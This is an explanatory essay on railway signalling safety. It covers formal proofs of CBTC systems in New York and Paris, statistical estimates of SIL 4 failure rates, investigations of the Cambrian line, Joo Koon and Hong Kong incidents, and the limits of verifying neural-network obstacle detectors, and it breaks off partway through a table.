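Whether two trains collide depends on the interlocking, the train protection and the data, as well as on brakes, drivers and rails. *CLEARSY's System level formal (proof based) verification for the cbtc* describes a proof covering all of these, carried out for New York City Transit between 2011 and 2013 on Line 7, the Flushing line. Thales was installing communication-based train control (CBTC) there, in which trains send their positions by radio and trackside computers send each train a limit on how far it may go. CLEARSY applied B to the whole system and did not intend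 to generate code.

Sabatier and Burdy (2013), in *Métro de New York CBTC Flushing Vérification formelle système*, explain the property at the centre of the proof. At every moment, each train must have a protection zone that meets three conditions:

- The train is entirely inside the zone, and its own brakes are enough to keep it there.
- The zone contains only locked points and no obstacle except the train itself.
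- The zone does not overlap any other train's zone.

Without the condition about brakes, a train that stayed in its zone only because it had hit the train in front would count as safe.

The proof is again by induction, over every event that can change a zone. A zone may grow only into space that the signalling has locked. It may shrink behind a train only where the train can no longer return, and in front only if the train will keep to the new limit or could still stop in time. For a CBTC train, the zone ends at the limit the train has accepted. For a train under manual control, it extends past the next trip stop, to the furthest point the train could reach after being tripped. A trip stop is a trackside device that applies the brakes of a train passing a red signal.

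### What the Flushing proof assumes

Sabatier and Burdy describe the list of assumptions as the main product of the work. These are some of them, in simplified form:

| Subject | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Braking | The emergency brakes achieve a guaranteed deceleration even with the worst brake faults and poor grip, and can overcome the steepest slope |
| Drivers | If a failed CBTC train restarts under manual control, the driver goes to the next signal slowly enough to stop within the visible distance |
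| Track data | The slopes and beacon positions in the database match the track |
| Installation and maintenance | Trains detect the positioning beacons only within their expected range |
| Train detection | No occupied section appears free, and no train is shorter than a stated minimum |
| Speed measurement | The two axles with sensors, one braked and one unbraked, do not slip together unnoticed |

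For each assumption, the documents define the terms, name the experts who can confirm it, and suggest how to test it. The proof includes the algorithms of the train control system but not its code, so it also depends on the assumption that the computers follow these algorithms. The supplier has to justify that assumption by other means.

Emergency route cancellation shows why it is useful to state assumptions precisely. When a signaller cancels a route while a train is approaching, the signal turns red and the interlocking keeps the points locked for a fixed delay. If the train has not yet reached the place from which its driver can see the signal, it will stop short of the signal. If it is already closer, it will stop before the delay runs out, either beyond the signal, where the track circuit (an electrical train detector in the rails) detects it and keeps the route locked, or short of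 the signal, where the driver waits.

This argument assumes that the driver can see the signal until the track circuit detects the train. But the driver loses sight of the signal slightly before reaching it, and detection begins slightly after it. If the signaller cancels the route while a train is standing in this gap, the points may unlock after the delay, and the driver, who cannot see the red signal, may drive on over them.

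About half the effort went into working out the argument in ordinary language, which involved about four hours of conference calls every two weeks between CLEARSY, Thales and New York City Transit. Modelling and proof in B took a third, and writing and review took the remaining sixth. The assumptions still changed while the engineers were translating them into B, which is a good reason to formalise an argument even when everyone already thinks it is rigorous.

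The proof does not produce a failure rate. Sabatier and Burdy point out that if the proved property may fail no more than once in 10⁹ hours, each assumption must hold at least that reliably. The requirement must be stricter if there are many assumptions. If any one of fifty could cause a collision by failing, and each failed at 10⁻⁹ per hour, the total would be 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is in the SIL 3 band. Some assumptions, such as the one about wheel slip, are explicitly probabilistic. Nobody could justify such a low failure rate for drivers obeying a rule, so the safety case must also consider how rarely trains depend on that rule. Audits and the analysis of equipment failures remain necessary, as Sabatier and Burdy stress.

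### An unwritten condition in Octys

RATP commissioned a similar proof for Octys, the CBTC system on its Lines 3, 5 and 9, which allows equipment from different suppliers to be interchanged. Experts had laid down some of its safety constraints without documenting the reasons, because suppliers did not want to reveal industrial secrets to each other. Bonvoisin feared that a future supplier might misinterpret these constraints. Work on the proof began in April 2016.

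*Safety Analysis of a CBTC System* (Déharbe, Molinero Perez and Sabatier, 2017) reports that the team assumed the old interlockings on these lines had been safe before Octys was added, and did not model their design. The team set out to prove that each function of Octys preserved that safety.

One of these functions lets Octys override failed track circuits. A failed circuit reports its section as occupied, which is safe but delays trains. Octys tracks the trains itself, and the interlocking treats the section as free if either source reports it free. When a train enters the section, the interlocking therefore registers it as occupied only once both sources report it occupied. The circuit takes about 200 milliseconds to do so, but Octys takes longer. If Octys takes too long, the interlocking might register the section behind the train as free before it registers the next one as occupied.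 It would then briefly register the train in neither section, and the points ahead of the train could unlock.

Let Tmax be the longest delay before the interlocking sees a newly entered section as occupied, and Tmin the shortest delay before it sees a vacated section as free. Suppose the front of a train of length L enters section 2 at time t, travelling at speed v. The interlocking sees section 2 as occupied by t + Tmax at the latest. The rear leaves section 1 at t + L/v, so the interlocking sees section 1 as free no earlier than t + L/v + Tmin. The first time must not be later than the second. In the worst case, with the shortest train at the highest speed, this gives:

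Tmax − Tmin ≤ shortest train length / highest speed

For example, if a 75-metre train travels at 20 metres per second (invented figures), the two delays may differ by at most 3.75 seconds. Déharbe and colleagues confirmed that the real parameters of Octys met the condition, but the source documents stated neither the condition nor the argument for it explicitly. In proving this function, they therefore found no danger, but they did find a limit that someone could later have broken unknowingly by running shorter or faster trains or installing slower equipment.

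The team also removed assumptions from the B models and checked that the proofs then failed, which showed that the models depended on those assumptions. No tool could detect whether a function described in some remote part of the documents bypassed everything the team had proved, so engineers had to read all the documents to rule this out.

RATP hopes to connect such proofs to PERF, which would then prove that each program's code guarantees what the system proof requires of it. In 2017 Déharbe and colleagues wrote that this had not yet been done. Alstom faced a similar gap with its Urbalis 400 system. Its engineers had proved in B that the trackside software met its specification, but they needed further models to relate the train positions it calculated to the real ones.

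### Who asks for proof in 2026

According to Railway Technology's profile of Prover Technology, the Paris Métro, the Swedish and Norwegian national railways and New York City Transit require formal verification as part of their safety assessments. This is a vendor's claim, but recent projects support some of it. Ter Beek and colleagues list proofs for the Swedish Transport Administration between 2018 and 2020, for a new family of relay interlockings at RATP between 2024 and 2026, and for SNCF's new ARGOS interlockings from Hitachi and Thales, where work began in 2023 and was continuing in 2026. They describe model checking of interlockings as routine at RATP, SNCF, Alstom and Siemens. One of these researchers works for CLEARSY, which sells such proofs.

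The standards do not require other railways to do the same. Suppliers could comply with EN 50128 by relying on tests, so ter Beek and colleagues go too far when they at one point call formal methods "mandatory" for the highest SIL. They say that EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128, confirms the earlier recommendations.

In Britain, Swansea University worked with the signalling company Invensys Rail to add a proof step between programming an interlocking and testing it. The proof was meant to find mistakes earlier and make testing cheaper, but James, Lawrence and colleagues wrote of this process that "Safety still relies on testing". James, Moller and Roggenbach report in *Software Model Checking of Interlocking Programs* that Swansea's work with Siemens Mobility between 2007 and 2022 brought the technique to readiness level 7, which on the usual nine-level scale means a prototype demonstrated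 in its working environment.

The obstacles have changed little since RATP set B aside for interlockings. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (2021) mentions the high initial cost, the mathematical notation that engineers have to learn, and tools that cannot handle large modern interlockings. *Models for formal methods and tools* (ter Beek, 2025) adds that no single technique has become dominant, and that railway engineers typically lack the knowledge to turn their own models into formal ones. Ter Beek and colleagues suggest that large language models might help by drafting formal requirements from ordinary text. Conventional tools would still do the proof, and signalling engineers would still have to check that the draft expresses the right rule.

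Most SIL 4 interlockings in service probably have no proof, though there seems to be no published count. Suppliers have installed computerised interlockings since 1978, but proofs for larger stations became practical only after 2000, and few infrastructure managers insist on them. Even RATP planned to put the first of its new relay interlockings into service in 2016 with traditional verification and introduce the proof later.

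## What the service record shows

Most SIL 4 interlockings entered service without a proof, but many have now run for decades. In a 2019 paper, Short examined whether that experience confirms the failure rate in the standards. Suppliers and railways rarely publish their failure records, so he had to work from public data. He concluded that the record does not yet demonstrate the SIL 4 rate, although he thinks fuller data might.

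### Seven hundred million hours

Short looked for the number of hours SIL 4 equipment had run. He found usable figures for on-board ETCS units and four types of interlocking, mostly in manufacturers' data sheets.

| Equipment | Number in service | Hours up to 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| ETCS on-board units | 12,950 vehicles (2018) | 3.0 × 10⁸ |
| SSI | about 750 (2007) | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| Westrace | 1,200 (2014) | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
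| LockTrac L90 | about 400 (2014) | 0.6 × 10⁸ |
| Elektra | 310 (2016) | 0.5 × 10⁸ |
| Total | | 7.1 × 10⁸ |

For each type of interlocking, Short assumed that the number in service grew steadily until the date of the figure and then stayed the same. On that assumption, SSI averaged 375 installations over its first 22 years and had 750 for the next 12. The L90 figure is rougher, because the manufacturer gave only the number of signals and Short assumed 50 per interlocking. For trains, he counted a third of the calendar hours, because trains do not run around the clock and the figures include units that railways had only ordered. He included interlockings older than the CENELEC standards because their designers already did most of what the standards later required.

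He had no count of unsafe failures, so he began with accidents, which are much harder to overlook. He knew of none caused by a SIL 4 signalling system. Zero accidents would give a rate of zero, so he assumed one, as is common in risk analysis. One accident in 7.1 × 10⁸ hours is a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour.

Short calls this a reasonable upper bound, but it has only 63% confidence, because equipment with exactly this accident rate would have a 37% chance of running for 7.1 × 10⁸ hours without an accident. At 95% confidence, the formula for failure-free operation gives an upper bound of 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour.

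### From accidents to unsafe failures

The SIL 4 band applies to dangerous failures, and most of these hurt nobody. To estimate how many occur per accident, Short used British records of trains passing signals at danger. Between 1992 and 2001 this happened just over 200 times a year in circumstances that could have led to an accident, and it caused four accidents in total, or one in about 500 cases. To allow for differences between railways, he assumed between 100 and 1,000 unsafe failures per accident. He rounded the accident rate to 10⁻⁹ per hour and arrived at 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ unsafe failures per hour, which is the SIL 2 band.

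This range is an upper limit on the rate of dangerous failures. Equipment that failed dangerously only once in 10⁹ hours would very probably have had no accidents either, so the accident record cannot show whether this equipment meets SIL 4. With the 95% bound, the range rises to between 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ and 4.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is partly in the SIL 1 band.

The comparison with signals passed at danger could mislead in either direction. A driver who passes a red signal may already be braking, whereas a driver who sees a false proceed signal has no reason to slow down, which would make accidents more frequent per failure. But a signal can also show a false proceed when no train is near, which would make them less frequent. The ratio is also uncertain because it is based on only four accidents. The expected number of accidents could statistically have been anywhere from 1.1 to 10.2, so the true ratio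 for signals passed at danger may lie between about 200 and 1,800.

Short then estimated the unsafe failure rate that fuller data might show. He doubled the interlocking hours to cover the types he had no figures for. For each interlocking he added 25 remote units, which connect it to the signals and points, and 25 axle counter evaluators, which detect trains by counting wheels. With 500 unsafe failures, the rate comes to about 10⁻⁸ per hour, the upper edge of the SIL 4 band. Short calls this a conjecture that needs more data.

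Even if his guesses are right, about 97% of the hours in this calculation come from the remote units and axle counters. Their good record would be weak evidence that an interlocking program can handle a cancellation and a new request within the same half second. The 95% bound would also be 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, which is in the SIL 3 band.

In the slides for his talk, Short answers two objections to this kind of counting. One is that he adds up the hours of different products. He replies that engineers also combine data from many sources to estimate the failure rates of components. That is fair if the question is whether SIL 4 development works on average, but a railway buying one product needs to know about that product. A bad product could easily go unnoticed, because one with an accident rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour would have a 37% chance of no accidents in 5 × 10⁷ hours of service.

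The other objection is that a thousand units running the same software provide evidence about only one program. Short argues that the program is running in a thousand different situations. This is a good reply because a thousand junctions will produce more unusual sequences than one junction observed for a thousand times as long.

### Speed restrictions lost on the Cambrian line

Accidents are a crude measure, and official investigations of single failures show more clearly how the software goes wrong. One investigation concerns the Cambrian lines in Wales, which have used a pilot installation of ETCS since 2011. The lines have no lineside signals, so a computer called the radio block centre sends each train its permission to move and its speed limits.

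Late on 19 October 2017, the radio block centre restarted itself, as it did 10 to 12 times a year when it encountered a situation its programmers had not foreseen. The restart erased the seven temporary speed restrictions from its memory. Another system, GEST, should have sent them again but did not, while its screen showed the signallers that all of them were in place. Three trains ran over the line the next morning before the driver of a fourth reported a fault. His train had gone through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h on the approach to a level crossing. The restriction was meant to give people at the crossing enough time to see a train coming.

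According to *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), the management of these restrictions had to reach SIL 4. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, had designed GEST only for SIL 2. It intended signallers to make up the difference by comparing the screen with a printed list after each restart. This check was useful only if the screen showed what the radio block centre held. But a single part of the GEST program both sent the restrictions and updated the screen. When that part stopped, probably because of a corrupted database, the restrictions did not reach the radio block centre and the screen kept showing old information. Automatic alarms monitored the data links on either side of that part, but nothing monitored the part itself.

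The fault began in the specification. The signallers' check needed a separate path for the data on the screen, but neither the system requirements nor the software requirements mentioned one. Engineers in France had written the software requirements, and a team in Spain, which probably did not know that separate paths were needed, developed the program. The hazard analysis included the possibility that GEST might display the wrong restrictions, but the test meant to cover this hazard did not check whether the signallers would get a warning if the software failed.

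The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, came close to finding the problem. GEST came from a project for a French high-speed line, and the assessor asked for proof that the original product had been independently assessed. Ansaldo STS had no safety case for GEST alone, so it supplied a review by SNCF, the French railway, which the assessor accepted. After that review, but before their ETCS equipment entered service, the French project's engineers moved the restrictions into memory that survives a restart. Ansaldo STS later considered the same change unnecessary in Wales because the signallers checked the screen.

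This failure is relevant to SIL 4 even though the software was SIL 2, because a SIL belongs to a function, and this function should have reached SIL 4. The assessors had accepted a mistaken argument for combining a weaker program with a human check.

### The collision at Joo Koon

On 15 November 2017, a train in Singapore ran into the back of another at Joo Koon station. The line was changing from its old signalling to a CBTC system made by Thales, which surrounds each train with a "bubble" that other trains may not enter. Malay Mail (2017), citing the first official account, reported that the front train lost a software protection feature when it passed a faulty signalling circuit. The new system then identified the front train as having three cars instead of six. The train behind, which was in automatic mode, miscalculated the distance and moved forward into the front train.

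The front train may also have lost an earlier layer of protection. *LTA's explanation raises more questions than answers*, a commentary by the Singapore politician Giam on the findings of the Land Transport Authority (LTA), describes two protective bubbles, the first of which disappeared as the train left the depot and the second when it passed the trackside device. The motoring magazine Torque reported LTA's explanation that the circuit was incompatible with the new system. Thales modified the circuit and began correcting the software.

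*Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (Khaw, 2018) described the cause as "a software logic issue". A train lost its protective bubble only if several failure conditions occurred in a specific sequence. Thales had not anticipated that sequence, so the hazard analysis missed it, and tests would have found it only by chance. The drivers and control room staff did not know that a train could lose its bubble, so they had no reason to take over from the automatic system. The second driver could not apply the emergency brake in time.

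The fault seems to lie in the design of the connection between the old and new signalling, and LTA later attributed it to the same design. The official statements are too brief to show whether the program violated its specification or followed one that overlooked this sequence.

Khaw did not give a SIL for the system, but keeping trains apart would normally be a SIL 4 function. In *Redefining rail systems verification and validation*, Bearfield, Van Gulijk and Thomas (2022) list not enforcing a correct movement authority among the failures for which European rules set a target of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour.

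The Joo Koon collision is therefore a problem for Short's premise that no failure of a SIL 4 system has caused an accident, since it happened before he wrote his slides. His calculation is unaffected because he had no figures for metros and left them out, but including their hours would require counting the accident too.

Short suggests imagining 50 metros, each with 50 trains and two on-board units per train, or 5,000 units. Running 16 hours a day for ten years, they would add 2.9 × 10⁸ hours and bring the total to about 10⁹. With one accident, the 95% bound is 4.7, rather than 3.0, divided by the hours. That gives 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour, compared with 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ without the metros and the accident. The collision therefore disproves the claim that there have been no accidents, but it would hardly change the estimate, provided it was the only one in those metros.

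### The collision during a drill in Hong Kong

Two trains collided near Central station on Hong Kong's Tsuen Wan line on 18 March 2019, while Alstom and Thales were installing a CBTC system there. The new system was not yet in passenger service. The operator, MTR, was running a night-time drill with 34 trains to practise for a computer failure.

Three computers could control that part of the line. The second ran in step with the first and would take over if it failed, and the third would take over if both failed. To stop bad data from disabling all three, the designers decided that the third computer should rebuild certain data after taking over instead of copying it from the others. This included data on conflict zones, such as crossovers, which only one train may enter at a time.

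A programming error prevented the third computer from rebuilding this data, according to the *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019) by Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department. When the computer took over during the drill, it had no record of a conflict zone at the Central crossover and let two trains in. One, travelling at 19 km/h, struck the side of the other, which was moving at 31 km/h. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day.

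The error came from a repair. According to a paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council, the contractor found in June 2017 that the program did not follow the original design, and changed the code in July. Tsang reported in the South China Morning Post that MTR blamed Thales for three errors in making this change. Littlewood and Strigini had warned that a bad repair can make software much worse. The error also complicates the argument for redundancy, because the engineers had added the failed step to protect the third computer from faults in the other two.

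Later checks missed the error because the design documents listed other data that the third computer would not copy but left out the conflict zones, so testers had no written requirement to test. The contractor also did not fully simulate conflicting routes after a failure of both main computers. After the accident, investigators ran the same software in a simulator under the same conditions, and it allowed the simulated trains into the crossover together. The right test would have revealed the fault, because it did not depend on a rare coincidence.

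EMSD does not state a SIL, but the contract required compliance with EN 50128 and EN 50129, and a consultant found that the contractor's work did not comply. The collision can fairly be taken as an example of what happens when a supplier does not follow the standards, though the contractor had issued a safety case and safety certificates. The independent assessor warned MTR in October 2018, February 2019 and March 2019 about weaknesses in how the software had been developed, and considered the likelihood of an unsafe event unacceptably high. But MTR had hired the assessor to judge whether the system was ready for passengers, not whether the tests themselves were safe. EMSD criticised MTR for relying too heavily on the contractor.

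This collision does not count towards an in-service failure rate, because the software had not been accepted for passenger use. It does show that an error could persist despite a supplier's checks, since this one remained for 20 months and through several software upgrades.

### Proven in use

A supplier may want to argue that another railway can rely on its product because it has run for many hours without a dangerous failure, rather than because its development process was good. This is called a "proven in use" argument. It is the failure-free test described earlier, carried out in service, and it depends on the same conditions about inputs, undetected failures and changes.

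Even if all of these conditions hold, few products have run for the 3 × 10⁸ hours that a SIL 4 claim needs. On Short's figures, SSI and Westrace could each support a failure rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, L90 about 5 × 10⁻⁸ and Elektra about 6 × 10⁻⁸, all in the SIL 3 band. Together, the on-board ETCS units just reach 10⁻⁸, but they do not all run the same program. The 750 SSI installations would have to run for about 23 years after 2019 to reach 3 × 10⁸ hours.

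The argument is much more practical at lower levels. For a rate below 10⁻⁶, the upper edge of the SIL 2 band, 342 units need to run for only a year.

The three incidents show how easily the conditions fail. On the Cambrian line, three trains passed without anyone reporting the missing restrictions, so a clean log for those hours would not have been evidence that the system was working. GEST's earlier history was also weak evidence, because its safety argument relied on a French version that was still changing. In Hong Kong, a code change introduced the error behind the incident, so any hours recorded before July 2017 would have come from a different program.

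Joo Koon is the clearest example of a fault that depended on the system's surroundings. LTA says the Thales system has existed for decades and has been adapted for 86 metros in 40 countries, but that no two CBTC systems are identical because each needs software logic customised for the local railway. The fault arose at the interface between the new system and an old trackside circuit in Singapore. Other metros did not have that circuit, so their trouble-free hours could not have revealed the fault.

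Strictly speaking, every repair also resets the count of service hours to zero, which is another reason products seldom accumulate enough hours for SIL 4. An engineer can sometimes argue that a small change could not have affected the rest of the program, but that argument relies on analysis, not the service record.

### The missing failure counts

Counting wrong-side failures directly would be far better than working from accidents, as Short does. The European total he found averaged just under 500 a year from 2011 to 2015, but it gives no causes and presumably covers every kind of signalling equipment, including old relays.

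The four interlocking types in Short's table have about 2,660 installations, which together run for 2.3 × 10⁷ hours a year. At the highest rate allowed for SIL 4, 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, they would have one about every four years. If even one in a thousand of the European failures came from these interlockings, they would have one every two years, about twice the allowed rate.

Short knows of "two or three" unsafe failures from first-hand accounts, and is unsure whether to count one that happened before the equipment entered service. If the other two occurred on equipment in his table, the rate would be at least 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. This is well within the SIL 4 band, but it is a lower bound based only on the failures one retired engineer heard about. His upper bound is up to 350 times higher.

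Railways may not have good counts of failures even in their private records. RAIB found that Britain's standard for reporting signalling failures had included a form for ETCS since 2008, but that no one had filled in its failure categories because there was too little experience with the technology. On the Cambrian line, staff deleted the GEST database and overwrote its logs while getting trains running again, so the corrupted database remains only the probable cause. In RAIB's *Report 17/2019* (2019), a statement issued with the investigation report, the chief inspector said that some incidents with the pilot system, including this one, "were potentially dangerous".

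RAIB recommended that Network Rail, which runs the infrastructure, improve how it records software failures and shares the lessons, and that the supplier find a technical solution for the lost restrictions. *RAIB Report*, a letter from Britain's rail regulator (Stewart, 2024), lists both recommendations as closed. Outsiders can use the industry's records only if someone publishes them. Short hoped his paper would provoke people into supplying the missing data, but no one seems to have published a count that separates SIL 4 software from other signalling equipment. Three years after his paper, Bearfield and colleagues still wrote that the link between applying the standard and the failure rate achieved "is not clearly proven".

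## Specifications, and why learned detectors lack one

Investigators could explain the collision in Hong Kong because they could compare the program with its design. The third computer should have rebuilt its data on conflict zones, but it did not. A specification makes such a comparison possible, but none exists for software that detects people, fallen trees and vehicles on the track from camera pictures. This software is usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters fitted to example pictures. Process, proof and diversity all depend on a specification, so they do not support such a detector in the way they support an interlocking.

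### What engineers use a specification for

One rule for the junction might be that no signal clears unless every set of points in its route is locked. In mathematical notation, for every signal s and every set of points p:

signal(s) = proceed ∧ p ∈ route(s) ⇒ locked(p)

The program stores a value for each of these terms, so engineers can check at any moment whether the rule holds. They use it in five ways:

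- **To identify faults.** EN 50716, the current railway software standard, defines a failure as a loss of the ability "to perform as required". If M clears over unlocked points, the program has failed, and the instructions that allowed it are faulty.
- **To set the expected result of a test.** A tester who requests the route from M while the points are still moving knows that M must stay red.
- **To trace requirements into code.** A reviewer can follow the rule to the lines that carry it out, and ask of any line which rule it serves.
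- **To compare diverse programs.** Two teams can program the rule separately, and if one program clears M over unlocked points and the other does not, it is clear which is wrong.
- **To prove the program.** The rule is the formula that the prover has to derive.

### Writing the rule over pixels

The corresponding rule for an obstacle detector is to report every object that endangers the train. For every picture I and every object o:

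visible(o, I) ∧ endangers(o) ⇒ reported(o, I)

The last term is the detector's output. The second is hard to define, because a plastic bag on the rails is harmless and a concrete block of the same size is not. The first is the hardest to define. A computer represents a picture as a list of numbers, with three colour values for each pixel, so someone would have to write a formula that is true of exactly those lists that show, for example, a person.

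*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) gives two conditions for specifying a pedestrian. The first describes an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing. Almost anything that meets it is a pedestrian, but it leaves out someone in a wheelchair and someone whose head is hidden. The second, being less than eight feet tall, includes almost every pedestrian, but also dogs and litter bins. Together the conditions settle the easy cases. A person lying on the track, the case that matters most to a railway, meets the second condition but not the first, so the conditions don't determine whether that person counts as a pedestrian.

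The first condition is not yet a statement about pixels, either. Shortened, it looks like this:

∃ l, l′, t, h ∈ I · leg(l) ∧ leg(l′) ∧ torso(t) ∧ head(h) ∧ connected(l, l′, t, h) ⇒ person(I)

A formula that defines a person by parts such as legs resembles the interlocking's rule for the points. The interlocking can apply its rule because it stores a value for "locked", but the camera has no stored value for "leg". A formula for a leg in wet trousers, seen from behind at dusk, is no easier to write than one for a person. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. The formula defines a concept that nobody can specify, but it relies on other concepts that nobody can specify either.

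The main difficulty in proving a learned obstacle detector correct is the lack of a formula for correct output, rather than the number of possible pictures. A colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels can take about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different values, but an interlocking also has far too many states to check one by one, and a prover can cover them because it has a rule to reason from. An obstacle detector written by hand in carefully reviewed Ada would lack the same formula.

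A railway can sometimes choose a requirement that is easier to write. Salay and Czarnecki suggest a conventional program that reports every object, whether or not it is a pedestrian. This helps little with a camera, because "object" is about as hard to define over pixels as "person". For a laser scanner, which measures distances, the rule could be to report anything solid in the space the train will pass through, although the train would then also stop for tall weeds.

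### Labelled pictures as a substitute

Developers of detectors work from examples instead. People draw boxes around the objects in many pictures, and a training program adjusts the network's parameters until the network's boxes match. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) uses these labels to define the detection of a pedestrian as safe if the network's box strictly contains the labelled one. This definition is precise enough for a tester to calculate whether the network meets it for any labelled picture. But nobody labels the pictures that a train takes in service, so the definition does not apply to them.

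*Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) describes the training data as an implicit specification, but says it is unclear how to turn it into a formal one. The specification is weak because it gives the correct answer only for the labelled pictures. Two networks can match every label and still give different answers for the next person on the track, and the data doesn't determine which is right.

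The detector's requirements must also be connected to those for the train. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point out in *The missing link* that safety requirements for automated driving apply to the whole vehicle, whereas those for the detector concern its own performance, and that safety cases lacked an argument connecting the two. They propose a template for one. Such an argument matters because the miss rate per picture does not determine how long a detector will overlook someone. Suppose that a detector misses a visible person in one picture out of a thousand and examines ten pictures a second. If the misses were independent, the probability of missing the same person in all ten pictures would be 10⁻³⁰. A detector with the same miss rate that misses people because their grey coats look like ballast may well miss them in all ten.

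### No design steps to review

In conventional development, engineers break the system requirements down into software requirements, then into components, and then into code. At each step, someone else checks the result against the step before. A reviewer might find the half-second mistake during one of these checks.

A network has no such steps, because the training program calculates the parameters directly from the pictures. Even a small image classifier has several million parameters, and no reviewer can tell which of them are used to recognise people lying down, or whether one of them should be 0.31 instead of 0.29.

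Conventional methods still apply to the software around the parameters. According to Annex C of EN 50716, this includes the program that defines the network's structure, the training algorithm, and the platform that runs the trained network. Applied well, these methods can show that the computer multiplies and adds the right numbers. As with the coded processor on Line 14, this is evidence that the computer calculates correctly, regardless of whether it is calculating the right thing.

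Two of the standard's other measures lose most of their value for a learned detector. The approved combinations of tests for SIL 4 include code coverage, which is how much of the code the tests have run. A network performs nearly the same multiplications for every picture, so a single picture may run almost all of its code. The standard also requires engineers to analyse the effects of any change. For an interlocking, they can trace which functions use the altered lines. When a detector has missed someone, developers usually retrain it with similar pictures added, which can alter every parameter, so they have to retest everything the old version got right.

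Reviewers can examine the training data, and Salay and Czarnecki want explicit requirements for it. It should cover the whole range of inputs and contain more examples of the riskier ones. A reviewer may well notice that the data has no pictures of people in wheelchairs. But even five hundred such pictures would not establish that the network will recognise the next person in a wheelchair.

### What neural-network verification proves

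Proof tools for neural networks do exist. The property they most often prove is local robustness, which means that the network f gives the same answer for every picture x′ that differs only slightly from a given picture x. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the property is:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i ⇒ f(x′) = f(x)

A tiny invented network shows how such a proof works. It sees two pixels with brightness a and b, each between 0 and 1, and reports an object if they contrast strongly enough:

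```
h1    = max(0, a − b)
h2    = max(0, b − a)
score = h1 + h2 − 0.3      (report an object if the score is above 0)
```

A person in a yellow jacket against dark ballast gives a = 0.8 and b = 0.2. The score is 0.3, so the network reports an object. If each pixel changes by up to 0.1, the difference a − b lies between 0.4 and 0.8, h2 stays at 0, and the score lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The score is always positive, so the network reports an object in every such picture.

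A person in a grey coat gives a = 0.5 and b = 0.45, so the score is −0.25 and the network does not detect the person. With the same changes, h1 can reach 0.25 and h2 can reach 0.15. Adding these upper limits gives a score of up to 0.1, so the tool cannot yet rule out a change of answer. But h1 and h2 are never positive together, so the tool splits the problem into two cases. The score is at most −0.05 where a is at least b, and at most −0.15 where a is smaller. This correctly proves that the network gives the same answer for every picture close to this one, but the answer is wrong because the network misses the person in all of them.

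Local robustness means that a network gives the same answer for pictures that look almost identical, whether or not that answer matches what is on the track. It is useful because small changes to a picture can completely change how a network classifies it, and a detector should not stop detecting a person because one pixel flickers. But it can show that the network is right about a picture only when someone already knows that the network's answer for an almost identical picture is right.

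### The networks that tools can handle

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. In 2025, eight teams entered and there were 25 sets of problems, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 13 tools and 30 sets. The networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest, an image classifier, belongs to a problem set from 2022, and many of the others date from 2022 to 2024, so the sizes in 2025 were probably similar. For five of the 2026 sets, the table gives the results of whichever tool scored highest on that set:

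| Task of the network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Recognising indoor objects | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Same answer after a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Classifying small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same answer after small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
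| Classifying small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | Same answer after small pixel changes | 139 | 39 | 22 |
| Judging the distance of a vehicle in generated pictures | 0.5 to 68 million | Reported distance close to the true one | 8 | 12 | 1 |

The two sets of photographs come from the team behind one of the competing tools. That team left out the easiest problems, so the undecided cases make the tools look somewhat weaker than they are. However, the properties are very narrow. In the indoor set, a typical camera movement is a hundredth of a millimetre, which a train at 20 metres per second covers in half a microsecond.

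Certified accuracy is a better measure of how much such proofs can cover. It is the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly and for which a tool can prove that small changes will not alter the answer. Ladner and colleagues report it for networks trained to make proof easier. One network classified 83.5% of 32-by-32-pixel photographs correctly, and its certified accuracy was 66.0% when each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

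One set of problems, on object detection, comes closer to what a railway needs. The tool has to prove that at least one of the network's boxes still detects the same object after any small change to the picture. To make this manageable, the researchers replaced the main part of a well-known detector with a much smaller network and used pictures of 52 by 52 pixels. The proof again starts from an object the network has already detected.

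The pictures of vehicles are a more ambitious attempt. A second network generates road scenes with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the tool checks whether the first network estimates that distance correctly in every scene within a given range. This has the form of a real safety property because the true distance is an input to the problem. But the proof covers only the vehicles that the generator can produce. If it never produces one lying on its side, the proof does not cover that case, and the generator has no specification to check it against.

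### Networks trained on similar pictures

Separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and networks can also fail together because their training data has the same gaps. If nobody collected pictures of people lying between the rails, two networks may both miss such a person, however different their structures are. Salay and Czarnecki say networks can be made diverse by using different kinds of model or different training data. In their example of a voting system, however, several kinds of model learn from the same data, so they still share its gaps.

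The competition's traffic sign problems provide some measured evidence. The researchers who contributed them trained networks of different designs on German signs and tested them on foreign ones as well. Two of the networks made mistakes at these rates:

| Network | German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|---|
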